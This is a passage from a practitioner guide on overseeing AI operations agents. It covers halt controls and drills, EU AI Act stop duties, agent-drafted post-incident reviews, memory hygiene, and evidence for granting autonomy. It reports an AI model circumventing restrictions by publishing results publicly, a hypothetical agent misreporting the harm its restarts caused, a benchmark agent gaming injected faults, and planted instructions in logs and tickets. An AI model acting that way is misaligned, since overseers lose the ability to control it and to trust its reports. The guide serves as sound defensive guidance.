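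Thirteen problems is a small sample, and the results on a second benchmark, ITBench, are less convincing than they look. STRATUS solved 9 of its 18 problems, but in eight problems it exploited the fact that restarting a failing program removed the injected fault. In a real system, a wrong setting would still be there after the restart. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, notes that the evidence for practices of this kind comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

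STRATUS also doesn't protect changes that other people make during a repair, so its undo could overwrite a setting an engineer has just adjusted. And because the undo agent is part of STRATUS, shutting down the system mid-repair stops the undo as well. The shop should keep the recorded state and the undo steps in its gateway, where an engineer can run them after the agent has been shut down.

### Handing the incident to a person

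Every halt should alert the on-call engineer so that someone takes over the incident. If an automatic halt at 3 a.m. only writes a line in a log, nobody will be working on the outage.

She needs to know what state the system is in before she reads about the investigation. The gateway can produce that summary from its own records:

| Item | At 14:24 |
|---|---|
| Finished | version 51 on machines 1 to 5 |
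| Half finished | machine 6 stopped, version 51 not yet started |
| Not started | machines 7 to 12, still on version 52 |
| To complete the change | restore version 51 on machines 6 to 12 |
| To undo it | restore version 52 on machines 1 to 6 |
| The agent's access | changes blocked, reads allowed |

The agent shouldn't write this summary, since whatever led to the halt may also have affected its account. It can still answer questions and run searches if it keeps its read access. If the engineer suspects that someone has planted instructions in the logs, she should revoke that access too.

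Halting the agent also does more harm the more the team relies on it. An engineer who has followed the incident from the start can take over in a minute or two, while one who has just woken up might need 15, during which 600 checkouts would fail at the shop. This delay is a reason not to halt an agent merely because its work looks unfamiliar, but it doesn't justify waiting while the agent deletes data. The team can settle many of these cases in advance by writing down which signs call for an immediate halt and by letting any on-call engineer order one without a second approval.

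### The duty to allow a stop under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk AI systems while the systems are in use. Under the version in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. These abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no time limit for the halt. Cutting the power to an agent in the middle of a repair might stop it without meeting the safe-state requirement.

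The provider can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), interprets the stop requirement to mean that there must be a way to deactivate the system, a procedure for doing so, or both.

Most operations agents will probably fall outside Article 14, for the same reason that they fall outside the Act's logging rules. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems that improve the service quality and operations of critical digital infrastructure, such as those that manage trouble tickets. For a system to be high-risk under the infrastructure entry, the organisation using it must also have been designated a critical entity under a separate EU directive. An agent at a waterworks without that designation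 would not qualify, even if it controlled a safety function. The guidelines were still a draft when the consultation on them closed in June 2026. Systems in use before the rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### A halt drill

A halt drill tests whether the controls work and whether the engineers can use them. The shop can run one in a test environment with an agent that makes a harmless change every six seconds, such as adding a numbered line to a file. The team programs this agent to ignore messages telling it to stop. The on-call engineer doesn't know in advance when she will be ordered to halt it. She should use the phone or laptop she would have with her at night, because Yue discovered only during the emergency that she couldn't stop her agent from a phone.

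| What the team measures | The shop passes if |
|---|---|
| Time from the order to the last change | it is at most 30 seconds |
| Changes after the order | there are at most six: five in 30 seconds and one in flight |
| New agent sessions in the next 15 minutes, with the alert still open | there are none |
| The agent's old credentials, tried on every system it could reach | every system refuses them |
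| A change left half finished on purpose | the engineer finds it and completes or undoes it within ten minutes |
| The engineer's own access | it still works |

The drill's times should come from the system that received the changes, because a control panel may show "stopped" while a job is still running. To test credentials, the drill has to revoke them as well as block the gateway. The team should also test its circuit breakers separately, by having the agent cross each limit with nobody watching.

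One successful drill is weak evidence of reliability. Even after ten passes in a row, the failure rate could be as high as 26%, since at that rate ten drills would all pass about 5% of the time. Engineers can automate the technical part of the drill to run every night, and run the full exercise a few times a year and after any change to the gateway or the login system.

The controls are most likely to fail during a large outage, when several agents may be active at once. To press the shop's stop button, the engineer must log in through the company's login service, reach the control page over the company's network and send a command to the gateway. If any of these three systems fails, the button could become unusable while an agent that is already connected keeps working. The drill should therefore include a round for each system, in which the team disables it in the test environment and then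 orders the halt.

To pass the drill, the engineer has to stop the agent within five minutes by a second route that doesn't use the disabled system. For example, she could shut down the agent's machine directly through an emergency account with the cloud provider that has its own password and second login step. She must be able to find the password without the company's network. At the drill's pace, the agent could still make 50 changes in those five minutes, plus one already in progress.

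The shop can reduce that number by giving the gateway permission to make the agent's changes for only one minute at a time. The stop service renews the permission every 30 seconds unless someone has ordered a halt. If the stop service fails or the gateway can't reach it, the permission runs out within a minute, and the agent can make at most ten more changes plus the one already in progress. Engineers should test this in the drill by disabling the stop service without halting the agent. However, the agent can't repair anything while the stop service is down, so engineers have to be ready to fix that outage by hand.

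## Using the agent in post-incident review

An agent can do much of the clerical work in a post-incident review, and because the incident is over, engineers can check that work without customers waiting for a repair. But a mistake in a review lasts longer than one in a brief, because engineers and agents may rely on the review for years.

### What a review is for

A review should produce an accurate timeline, an explanation of how several conditions combined, and a list of changes that people will carry out.

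*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of 22 failures in a live system of AI agents, describes a protocol for explaining a failure. Reviewers look for a trigger that set off the failure, an amplifier that spread it, and a concealer that hid it until a person noticed. To find out why it happened when it did, they also look for conditions that were harmless separately and had never occurred together before.

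For the shop's checkout incident, the review might list these:

| Role | Condition | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The 14:00 release sometimes left database connections open. | Close them. |
| Amplifier | The release went to all 12 machines at once. | Release to one machine first. |
| Concealer | The load test ran for three minutes, and the connections took six to run out. | Test for 30 minutes. |

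Suppose the team had sped up releases in the spring by cutting the load test from 30 minutes to three. The shorter test did no harm until a release leaked connections. If the review identified only the leak, the team would make a small code fix, and the same short test would miss the next slow leak.

The list of changes helps only if someone makes them. *Dead Ends or Data Goldmines?* (Kolesnikov, 2025) reports that the online retailer Zalando keeps an incident open until engineering leaders agree that the team has made enough progress on prevention. Google's command-line agent can file each change as a task and assign it to an engineer. This saves typing, but the engineer still has to agree to do the work.

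### What to give the agent and what to ask people

The agent can gather evidence, build the timeline, write a first draft and search for similar past incidents, and someone can check all of this work against records. Other parts of the review depend on things that may not have been recorded: what the responders saw, why their choices made sense at the time, and which changes are worth the effort.

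For example, an agent that had only the shop's action log might write that the engineer delayed the rollback by eight minutes. If the reviewer asked her, she would explain that she was testing the old version on the new orders. The team might then automate that test, which could have saved up to 320 checkouts. A reminder to act faster would only encourage the next engineer to skip the test.

Writing reviews also trains people. Palcuie says teams he worked on gave the job to less experienced engineers so they would learn how the system fits together, although nobody enjoyed assembling timelines. If an agent writes the draft, those engineers could check it and interview the responders instead.

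### Rebuilding the timeline

Records of what people did during an incident are scattered across several tools. Google's IRM-Analyzer collects chat messages, incident notes and typed commands, and uses a language model to pick out the events, actions, tools and explanations engineers considered. It then arranges these into a timeline. As Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain, Google uses the timelines to improve its playbooks and to train and test its agents.

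Engineers check one important part of this record when they accept or correct the software's suggestions about which actions ended the incident. The white paper describes no similar check for the rest of the timeline and doesn't report how accurate it is. The system also can't recover an explanation that an engineer considered but never wrote down, or mentioned only in an unrecorded phone call.

An agent can produce a wrong timeline even from complete records. Suppose the shop's engineer writes "rolled back, looks fine now" in the chat at 14:31, and the agent uses the time of the message as the time of the rollback. Failures stopped at 14:27, so the timeline shows the service recovering before the rollback. A reader could reasonably conclude that the release did not cause the failures. Each timeline entry should therefore give the time of the event, the time someone recorded it, and a link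 to the source.

### How good machine-written reviews are

The most detailed study tested short summaries of security incidents, a simpler task than a full review. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, the records of 50 closed incidents at Google. Fifteen security analysts then read incident records and compared the model's summaries with the ones people had written at the time. They preferred the person's summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. Their reasons show different weaknesses:

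| Quality | Counted against the model's summary | Counted against the person's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42% | 4% |
| Completeness | 35% | 41% |
| Suitable length | 17% | 11% |
| Readability | 2% | 14% |

People's summaries were nearly always accurate but often left out details. The model's were easier to read but contained false statements far more often. In one, the model gave an incident's internal codename as the name of the malware. In another, it attributed a security analyst's advice to a support engineer. It also wrote that a project's owner was working to improve security, which the records didn't mention. That kind of error could be especially harmful in a review, because readers may think someone is already fixing the problem.

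The results were better when people edited the model's drafts. Analysts changed a median of 27% of the text. Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries, preferring the edited draft in 77% of comparisons and the original in 11%. But the originals came from everyday work, while the analysts edited the drafts for a study and may have taken more care. A fairer comparison would have used the summaries that participants wrote from scratch in the same study. Editing took an average of 250 seconds and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could be due to chance.

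Google (2024) had earlier reported a more favourable trial. Security teams rated a model's summaries 10% higher than people's without knowing who had written them, and drafting time fell by half. The later study is a better guide to accuracy because it counted factual errors separately. The results of both studies show that some human checking is necessary, and Google required a person to review every draft.

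Newer models can work from raw logs. *SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) turned 90 public incident reports into artificial logs, averaging 56,000 entries each, and asked 14 models to write structured summaries. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, scored highest with 0.73 out of 1, just below the paper's 0.75 threshold for a reliable reconstruction. Each summary cost $1.56 and took about seven minutes at the cheaper of the two settings that reached this score.

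The best models came close to full marks for diagnosis but typically scored only 0.7 to 0.8 for describing how the incident developed and for supporting their claims with evidence. Where GPT-5.4 scored lowest on evidence, it had usually left out or misread the decisive log entries. The benchmark may favour OpenAI's models because GPT-5.2 helped produce the logs and the reference answers and was also one of the two judges. The other judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranked the models in almost the same order, but neither judge saw the logs.

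Palcuie reports the opposite pattern at Anthropic. He gives Claude the incident's chat channel, a transcript of the video call and a template, and finds that it assembles the timeline well but is bad at identifying causes. It settles on one cause, such as a release, when the incident also depended on the company processes that let the release through. Palcuie adds that Claude doesn't know the history of a ten-year-old system and can't know, for example, why the team never tested switching to its secondary database.

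The two findings are compatible because they are based on different definitions of a cause. In SLS-Bench, the right diagnosis is a chain of technical failures that shows up in the logs. But a fallback might be untested because of a cancelled project or a manager's decision three years earlier, which no log would contain. So a model can score well on diagnosis and still write a review that misses the conditions most worth changing.

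A short prompt is unlikely to produce a usable draft. Datadog's *How We Optimized LLM Use for Cost, Quality, and Safety* reports that the company spent more than 100 hours on the structure and instructions for its review-writing feature. The problems included the model ignoring instructions, repeating itself and occasionally inventing facts.

### Checking a draft

Palcuie asks Claude to insert a "todo for a human" wherever it is unsure, and his team doesn't treat a review as official until people have resolved all of these notes. This is useful but catches only the mistakes that the model suspects. Someone also has to check the confident statements:

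1. **Compare every time with its source.** The checker opens the metric, log entry or message behind each entry and confirms the time, the time zone and the event. Software can do much of this for entries from the action log. Times taken from chat need a person, because "a few minutes ago" is easy to misread.

2. **Look for missing people and events.** The checker compares the names in the draft with the on-call schedule and the list of people on the call, and compares the changes in the draft with the gateway's records. At the shop, customer support might have received its first complaint at 14:07 and had no way to alert the engineers. A draft based on the engineers' chat would leave this out, along with a chance to detect the next incident two minutes sooner.

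3. **Ask what evidence would overturn each stated cause.** If open connections had been climbing since noon, the 14:00 release could not be the whole explanation. The team can test the claim about the load test too, by running the faulty version through the old 30-minute test. If it passes, the shorter test made no difference.

4. **Have the responders correct the draft.** Each should write a few notes from memory before reading it, since a fluent account may influence what they remember. They should then send their corrections separately, so that the most senior person doesn't settle every disagreement. If two accounts still conflict, the review should include both.

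The team should keep the agent's draft with the final version of each review. If engineers keep correcting the same kind of error, the team can change the agent's instructions. If engineers rarely change anything, someone should recheck a few reviews from the beginning, because the drafts may be good or nobody may be reading them closely.

### When the agent took part in the incident

Suppose the payment company responds slowly one night and checkouts begin to time out. The shop lets its agent restart the checkout service without approval. The agent restarts it at 02:10 and 02:25, then alerts the engineer at 02:40. Afterwards it writes: "Slow responses from the payment company caused failed and missing orders. I restarted checkout twice to reduce the impact."

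The records differ from the agent's account. The payment company was slow from 02:04 to 02:50, and the restarts didn't reduce the failures. Each restart also interrupted payments that were under way, so 20 customers paid without receiving an order. No such cases occurred before 02:10. The incident therefore had two causes, but the agent attributed all the harm to one of them.

The reviewer should check the agent's account against other evidence, since agents can misreport their own work. The action log is the primary record of what the agent did, and the payment company's records and the shop's orders show what followed. The engineers' statements are also evidence, especially of what they thought the agent was doing when they took over.

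A person should lead the review of an incident in which the agent acted, preferably someone who neither built the agent nor approved its permissions. If the agent drafted the review, whatever made a restart look sensible during the incident could make it look sensible again, and another model may share the same weakness. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI went further and let outside researchers examine its records.

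The review should identify the conditions behind an agent's mistake, just as it would for an engineer's. It should find out why the gateway allowed a restart while payments were in progress, why two restarts didn't set off a circuit breaker that waits for a third, and why the agent took 36 minutes to alert anyone. It should also examine what the agent had read. If that included a playbook that recommended restarting checkout whenever payments timed out, replaying the incident with and without the playbook would show whether it changed the agent's choice.

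Post-incident reviews may become much harder. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects an incident in which agents fail to repair a complex fault and make it worse before any person joins. Engineers would then have to understand both the fault and the agents' behaviour, perhaps while the agents were still trying to repair it. He argues that people know how to reason about their coworkers, but that agents can pursue a goal in ways nobody would expect. He says he has no idea how people will respond to the agents' role afterwards. Although this scenario is a forecast, it is a good reason to put the agent's actions, the engineers' actions and the state of the service on one timeline, so that a reviewer can see which change came before which failure.

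### Looking for patterns across reviews

A single review can't show that the same weakness has caused ten incidents. Finding such patterns by hand is slow because reading each review carefully takes 15 to 20 minutes, and Zalando has thousands. Kolesnikov and his colleagues built a chain of model calls that summarises each review, sorts the summaries by technology, describes the part each technology played and then looks for common patterns. This cut the analysis from days to hours and showed that configuration errors repeatedly caused incidents involving Amazon's S3 storage service. Zalando then automated its checks on configuration changes, which Kolesnikov credits with preventing 25% of later incidents in its data stores.

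The early versions used small models that made up content in up to 40% of cases. One model made up a DynamoDB failure because the title of a linked playbook mentioned that database. With Claude Sonnet 4, such fabrication became negligible, but in about 10% of cases the model still attributed the incident to a technology that the review only mentioned.

An error rate of 10% can badly distort the totals. Suppose a company has 1,000 incident reviews. Its order database caused 50 of the incidents, and another 300 reviews mention the database although it was not the cause. If the model classifies the 50 correctly but also attributes 10% of the 300 to the database, the report will show 80 database incidents, 30 of them false. Managers relying on that total might replace a database that works well.

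Zalando's staff first compared every description with the original review, and later checked a random 10% to 20% of each batch. The models never became reliable at extracting numbers such as repair times and lost sales, so the company takes those from a separate incident database. A person still edits the final report.

### When reviews become the agent's memory

Past reviews can also help an agent investigate later incidents. SIGOPS's *The Long Game* describes agents that write a review after each resolved failure and save it in a knowledge base. When a new incident occurs, the agents use a summary of the system and relevant old reviews to form an early guess about where the fault is, instead of searching everywhere.

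*FixItFlow* (2026) turns past incidents into troubleshooting guides. In its evaluation, incidents linked to a guide ended about 2.3 times faster, but that may be because they were more familiar and easier to fix.

A wrong review would misdirect the next investigation. Suppose a review blames the payment company for a fault in the shop's own code. During a similar incident, the agent retrieves that review, searches the payment logs first, finds a few ordinary errors and blames the payment company again. An engineer who later finds five reviews that agree may take this as strong evidence, even though four of them copied the first.

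Whether such errors die out depends on how many new wrong reviews each old one produces:

R = n × p × (1 − c)

Each wrong review that the agent can retrieve leads to an average of R = n × p × (1 − c) more, where n is the number of later investigations that retrieve it, p is the chance that the agent repeats the mistake, and c is the share of the resulting wrong reviews that people catch before the agent can use them. If n is 3 and p is 0.5, then without checking R is 1.5, and the number of wrong reviews keeps growing. If people catch half of them, R falls to 0.75, and ten wrong reviews lead to about 30 more before the errors die out (10 × 0.75/0.25). If people catch 80%, R is 0.3, and the ten lead to about four more. The true values will vary, but even imperfect checking can stop errors from multiplying.

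Amazon's Kiro team saves each correction to its agent and adds it to every future session, so the agent shouldn't need the same correction twice. But Somarouthu reports that the program that saved these corrections once accepted whatever text was waiting. When a session was interrupted, it stored raw ticket comments as corrections.

The team fixed this by checking that every entry has the required format and by removing bad entries each night. The format check keeps out stray comments, but not false lessons that are correctly formatted. Separately, one outdated line in the documentation led to errors in several tickets. The agent now corrects documentation that has misled it, which helps only if the correction is right.

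A bad correction can do more harm than a bad playbook, because corrections enter every session, while the agent opens a playbook only when a ticket matches. Ticket comments may also contain text from outsiders, so an instruction an attacker planted there could stay in the agent's memory long after the attack. Kiro's engineers review the playbooks the agent drafts the same way they review code, and corrections deserve at least as much care.

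The shop could store each lesson with its origin and an expiry date:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Lesson | If checkout requests are waiting for database connections, compare the number of open connections before and after the latest release. |
| Applies to | checkout service, while all its machines share one supply of connections |
| Source | review of the checkout outage, with links to the metrics |
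| Based on an earlier lesson | no |
| Approved by | the engineer who handled the incident |
| Expires | after six months, or when the team changes how checkout connects to the database |

Linking each lesson and playbook to its source review lets an engineer see whether five lessons are based on five incidents or on one. If a review turns out to be wrong, the team can use the links to find and withdraw every lesson and playbook based on it, which would otherwise stay in use even after the review was corrected.

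Expiry is meant to remove lessons that are no longer true. A redesign can make a lesson wrong before its expiry date, so the release system should also flag every lesson about a service when the service's design changes. An engineer should review each expired lesson and renew, rewrite or delete it, and the agent shouldn't use the lesson until she has decided.

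## Deciding when to give the agent more freedom or less

A new agent should start without permission to change anything, and the team should grant permission for one kind of action at a time. Before granting each permission, the team should decide what evidence would justify it and what would lead them to revoke it.

### Four steps from watching to acting

| Step | What the agent does | What the team should show before going further |
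|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | investigates live incidents, while its proposals stay hidden from the responders | It usually proposes the right action in time to help, and proposes nothing on false alarms. |
| Advice (L1) | gives the engineer a brief, and she acts | It names the exact action. The gateway, the dry run and the halt all work. |
| Action with approval (L2) | carries out what the engineer approves | Its proposals for this action have a long record without harm, and the team has tested the undo. |
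| Unapproved action (L3) | carries out one narrow, reversible kind of mitigation alone | The record stays clean. |

Google's criteria get stricter along the same path. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, L1 requires little more than having tools that people use. L2 requires more confidence that the agent reliably proposes correct actions, and a safe way to carry them out. Before the move to L3, which they call critical, an agent must show "sustained, statistically significant success rates" on incidents whose right answers experts have verified. It then gets L3 only for specific, well-bounded scenarios. They don't specify the success rate or the number of incidents required. L4 requires an agent that can work through incidents nobody planned for, and a company with a few dozen incidents a year would struggle to collect evidence of that ability.

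Shadow mode is harder to score than a replay test because nobody carries out the agent's proposals. Suppose that at 14:16 the agent proposes restoring version 51, and the engineer does so at 14:22 and the failures stop. That is good evidence that the agent was right. If it had proposed a restart instead, nobody could be sure what the restart would have done, so two engineers would have to judge the proposal from the telemetry. Proposals made after the engineer has acted shouldn't count, because by then the telemetry shows what she did.

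Tane (2026) suggests a simpler trial in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*. A team picks its noisiest alert, gives an agent read access, and has it post its findings before any engineer looks. After two weeks, the team counts how often an engineer concluded something the agent hadn't. The trial takes little effort and is worth doing, but it overstates the agent's ability for two reasons. First, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Second, an alert that everyone dismisses unread is probably false nearly every time, so an agent that always answered "nothing is wrong" would do well.

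### Why permission should attach to a kind of action

Suppose that over replays and months of shadow mode the shop's agent has proposed 200 actions, and reviewers judged 193 of them (96.5%) to be right:

| Action | Proposals | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Restart one checkout machine | 180 | 179 (99%) |
| Restore the previous version | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| Switch to the spare database | 5 | 2 (40%) |

The agent could reasonably be allowed to do the restarts without approval, but it has been wrong more often than right about the database, where a mistake would also do the most damage. A manager who saw only the 96.5% might let it do all three without approval.

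The permission should spell out its conditions. The shop's might read: "The agent may restart one checkout machine at a time, at most twice an hour, after the machine has finished its payments, while at least ten of the 12 machines are healthy and no release is in progress." The gateway can check each of these conditions.

The agent should be allowed to take reversible actions first. Kim, the Krafton engineer, made a similar point in TechTarget's conference report, saying that AI can still misjudge an incident and that the risk is too high if it then takes a critical action that is hard to roll back. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. It found them fairly comfortable with bounded, low-risk access but much less comfortable with destructive actions, privileged access and sensitive data. The paper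 also recommends that tools distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. If the shop's engineer rejects a restart, the record should show whether she meant "not during this sale" or "never for this fault", since only the second should count against the permission.

### How many clean trials are enough

If an action does harm with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

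p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n trials without causing harm, the upper limit on its harm rate is about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So 300 clean trials support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. If the true rate were 1%, a clean run of 300 would happen only about 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a disaster in a given operation.

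What rate is low enough depends on what the harm would cost. At night, an agent that acts alone could spare the shop the 15 minutes an engineer needs to wake up and take over, or about 600 failed checkouts. If a harmful restart would stop all checkouts for an hour, it would cost 6,000. The agent would break even at a harm rate of 600/6,600, or 9%, and about 33 clean trials would support that. If a harmful database switch could lose a full day's orders, 144,000 of them, the break-even rate falls to 0.4% and the team needs about 720 clean trials. (Both figures assume that every harmless action helps, which is generous.)

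Few companies will collect that many from live incidents. Krafton had 24 incidents in 2026 by 10 June, which is about 54 a year. At that rate, collecting 300 would take five and a half years, and 3,000 would take 55. If only one incident in four needed a restart, 300 restarts would take 22 years.

Replay tests can supply much of the missing evidence, but they show only whether the agent chooses the right action. To test whether the action then works, the team can run the restart hundreds of times in a test environment. If 300 clean replays put the rate of harmful choices below 1%, and 600 clean restarts put the rate of harmful executions below 0.5%, each with 95% confidence, then the total rate is below 1.5% with at least 90% confidence.

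Pooling data from several companies also helps. A vendor may have seen its agent restart machines thousands of times, and a customer should ask how often it did so on its own, on which version, and how often it did harm. Public claims rarely include these details. In TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding*, a founder of the vendor Komodor says its agent solves around 30% of cases without a person and stresses that the company validated accuracy first, but the article doesn't include a count of harmful actions.

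All of this assumes that the trials are independent and the probability stays constant, two conditions that O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, attaches to the rule. Operations data easily violate both.

Repeated faults are the most common problem. If 300 trials consist of 30 faults replayed ten times each, and the ten runs of each fault always turn out alike, the team effectively has 30 trials and a bound of 10%. Likewise, if the agent restarts the same leaky service every night and the result is always the same, those restarts count as one trial.

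The agent's probability of failure changes when the model changes or when conditions arise that the trials didn't include. Three hundred successful rollbacks don't show whether the agent can safely roll back a release that changed the database's format if none of those 300 releases changed it. Engineers can also bias the sample unintentionally by giving the agent easy incidents and handling the frightening ones themselves.

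The third condition is that someone would have noticed the harm. If reviewers catch only half of all harmful actions, the bound doubles to 6/n, so 300 apparently clean trials support a bound of only 2%. For example, an agent that loses a few orders at each restart could build up a very good record if nobody notices the losses.

### When approval becomes a habit

A long run of approved actions at L2 is weaker evidence for moving an agent to L3 than it seems, because people stop reading the requests they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

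The most detailed figures come from coding, where Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one request partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action, stopped 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier let through, so using both would have stopped 943.

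Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the approval requests with the classifier, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake. An engineer who approves one rollback a week for a service she knows is in a different position from someone clicking through a hundred requests in a day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. But I would not expect experience alone to keep her careful, because according to The Decoder, the share of sessions in which Claude Code's users approve everything automatically starts at about 20% and rises as they gain experience.

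Other studies had similar findings. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked even less than approving each action did, so conditions written for L3 may also fail to block such actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

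More requests can therefore mean less protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that someone who gets five requests will read them, while someone on the three-hundredth will keep clicking without reading. This result comes from a model, not a study of people. Microsoft similarly argues that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, as cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

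How a request is framed may matter too. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of single requests. People can reject a plan over taste as well as safety, so the gap doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully. Still, the shop could reasonably ask its engineer to approve a whole repair once, with the dry run's result and the undo steps in front of her.

When deciding about L3, the team should judge the agent's proposals by what later reviews found, not by whether engineers approved them. A harmful proposal that an engineer rejected still counts as harmful, because at L3 nobody would have rejected it. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so software should not turn them into a standing permission.

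### What should move the agent back down

| Event | Why the old record is in doubt | Drop to | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The harm rate may have changed. | shadow mode | Repeat the replay tests, then a period of shadow mode. |
| Changed tools | The same request may have a different effect. | approval for actions that use them | Repeat the tests of those actions. |
| Missed halt drill | A mistake would last longer. | approval for every action | Fix the fault and pass the drill. |
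| Unexplained gap in the log | The record may be missing harmful actions. | read-only access | Explain the gap. |
| Harmful action | The estimated harm rate was too low. | approval for that action and any that share its cause | Fix the cause and collect new trials. |

The first row requires the most work. Providers replace their models every few months, so an agent that needed 300 new live trials for each version would never reach L3. The shop can keep its agent on the same version for as long as the provider offers it, and rely on replays for most of the evidence a new version needs.

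Earlier trials still count after the agent takes one harmful action. With one harmful action in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such actions is about 4.7/n. That is 1.6% for 300 trials, and the team would need about 474 trials in total to get back to 1%. The team may want to declare the cause fixed and restart the count from zero. This is fair if the agent really has changed, but then the earlier clean trials don't count either.

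Teams should also expect to demote some agents. An agent with a true harm rate of 0.5%, half the shop's limit, still has a 78% chance of at least one harmful action in 300 trials.

The gateway can apply most of these rules automatically. Any on-call engineer should be able to lower the agent's level on their own, but raising it should require someone who didn't build the agent.

### How OpenAI paused a model and brought it back

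OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model that had failed in ways pre-release tests missed, then later partly restored it. OpenAI had given staff limited, monitored access to the general-purpose model, which could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it published results on a public site, although its instructions allowed only an internal channel.

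OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

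That order of work also makes sense for an operations team, though OpenAI gives no counts and judged its own results. Tests built from past failures can't show that the next failure will resemble them. The post is dated 20 July 2026, the same day OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to agents it had been testing.

Checks on single requests can miss a sequence of acceptable steps that can lead to an unacceptable result. The monitor addresses this problem, and the shop's permission for restarts guards against it by requiring at least ten healthy machines.

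### Whether agents should answer first

Tane wants to go much further than one narrow class of action. He would put agents in front of every alert and give them a tool to page a person. His best argument is that teams set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they ignore a 3% slowdown or a queue that looks slightly odd for a Tuesday. An agent could look at all of these and catch some faults before customers notice. Tane is building a company, Polylane, on this idea.

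There is some support for giving agents more freedom. Anthropic uses Claude as first responder when its automatic software tests fail, a narrow area where mistakes seldom reach customers directly. Vendors are moving the same way. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that NeuBird has made an agent the incident commander, but the article is event coverage from a paid media partner and offers no measured results. Palcuie doesn't think Claude can do the job yet but would like it to, and says on-call work harms people's sleep, attention and relationships.

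More checks also mean more false alarms. If a team ran 5,000 checks a day and each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the agent would get five a day. If it acted on one in 20 of them, it would make a needless change to production every four days.

Hochstein replied to Tane a day later. He sees operations as a control problem. A controller that can handle many different states has to be complex, and greater complexity makes it harder for people to predict. He points to the crash of Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which the unexpected behaviour of complex control systems played a part. He accepts that agents will fix many incidents, but he and Tane disagree about what happens when an agent can't fix one. Tane expects it to page someone, while Hochstein expects it to keep trying and make things worse first.

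In the benchmark studies, agents often settle on one explanation too early and hold on to it, which is some support for Hochstein's worry. But a team doesn't have to leave the decision to the agent, because the gateway can page an engineer after the first failed repair, or after ten minutes without recovery, and block further changes until she answers. The agent would still handle the easy incidents alone. These rules wouldn't help if a repair made the service look healthy while it was still losing orders.

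### What happens to the engineers' skills

Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual intervention skills artificially once AI takes over routine mitigation. They want engineers to design the limits, label the test incidents and govern the agents instead. The case for this is that Google expects up to four times as many code changes, too many to handle by hand, and that practising manual rollbacks takes time away from work on safeguards that protect every service.

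Palcuie worries that engineers will stop learning from incidents. If Claude finds the error and suggests a rollback that works, the engineer who approved it may have learned nothing. Junior engineers lose the easy incidents they used to train on, and then have to handle, without that practice, the hard ones the model can't fix. He adds that people fix the fault behind an alert partly so that it won't wake them again, and an agent that quietly restarts the service removes that incentive. The shop could have the gateway file a task for a person after the third automatic repair of the same fault.

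The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is when she has to step in. This is how Mitchell and colleagues summarise the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The shop has about 60 incidents a year, or 12 for each of its five engineers. If the agent handles 45 of them, each engineer gets only three, all of which the agent failed at.

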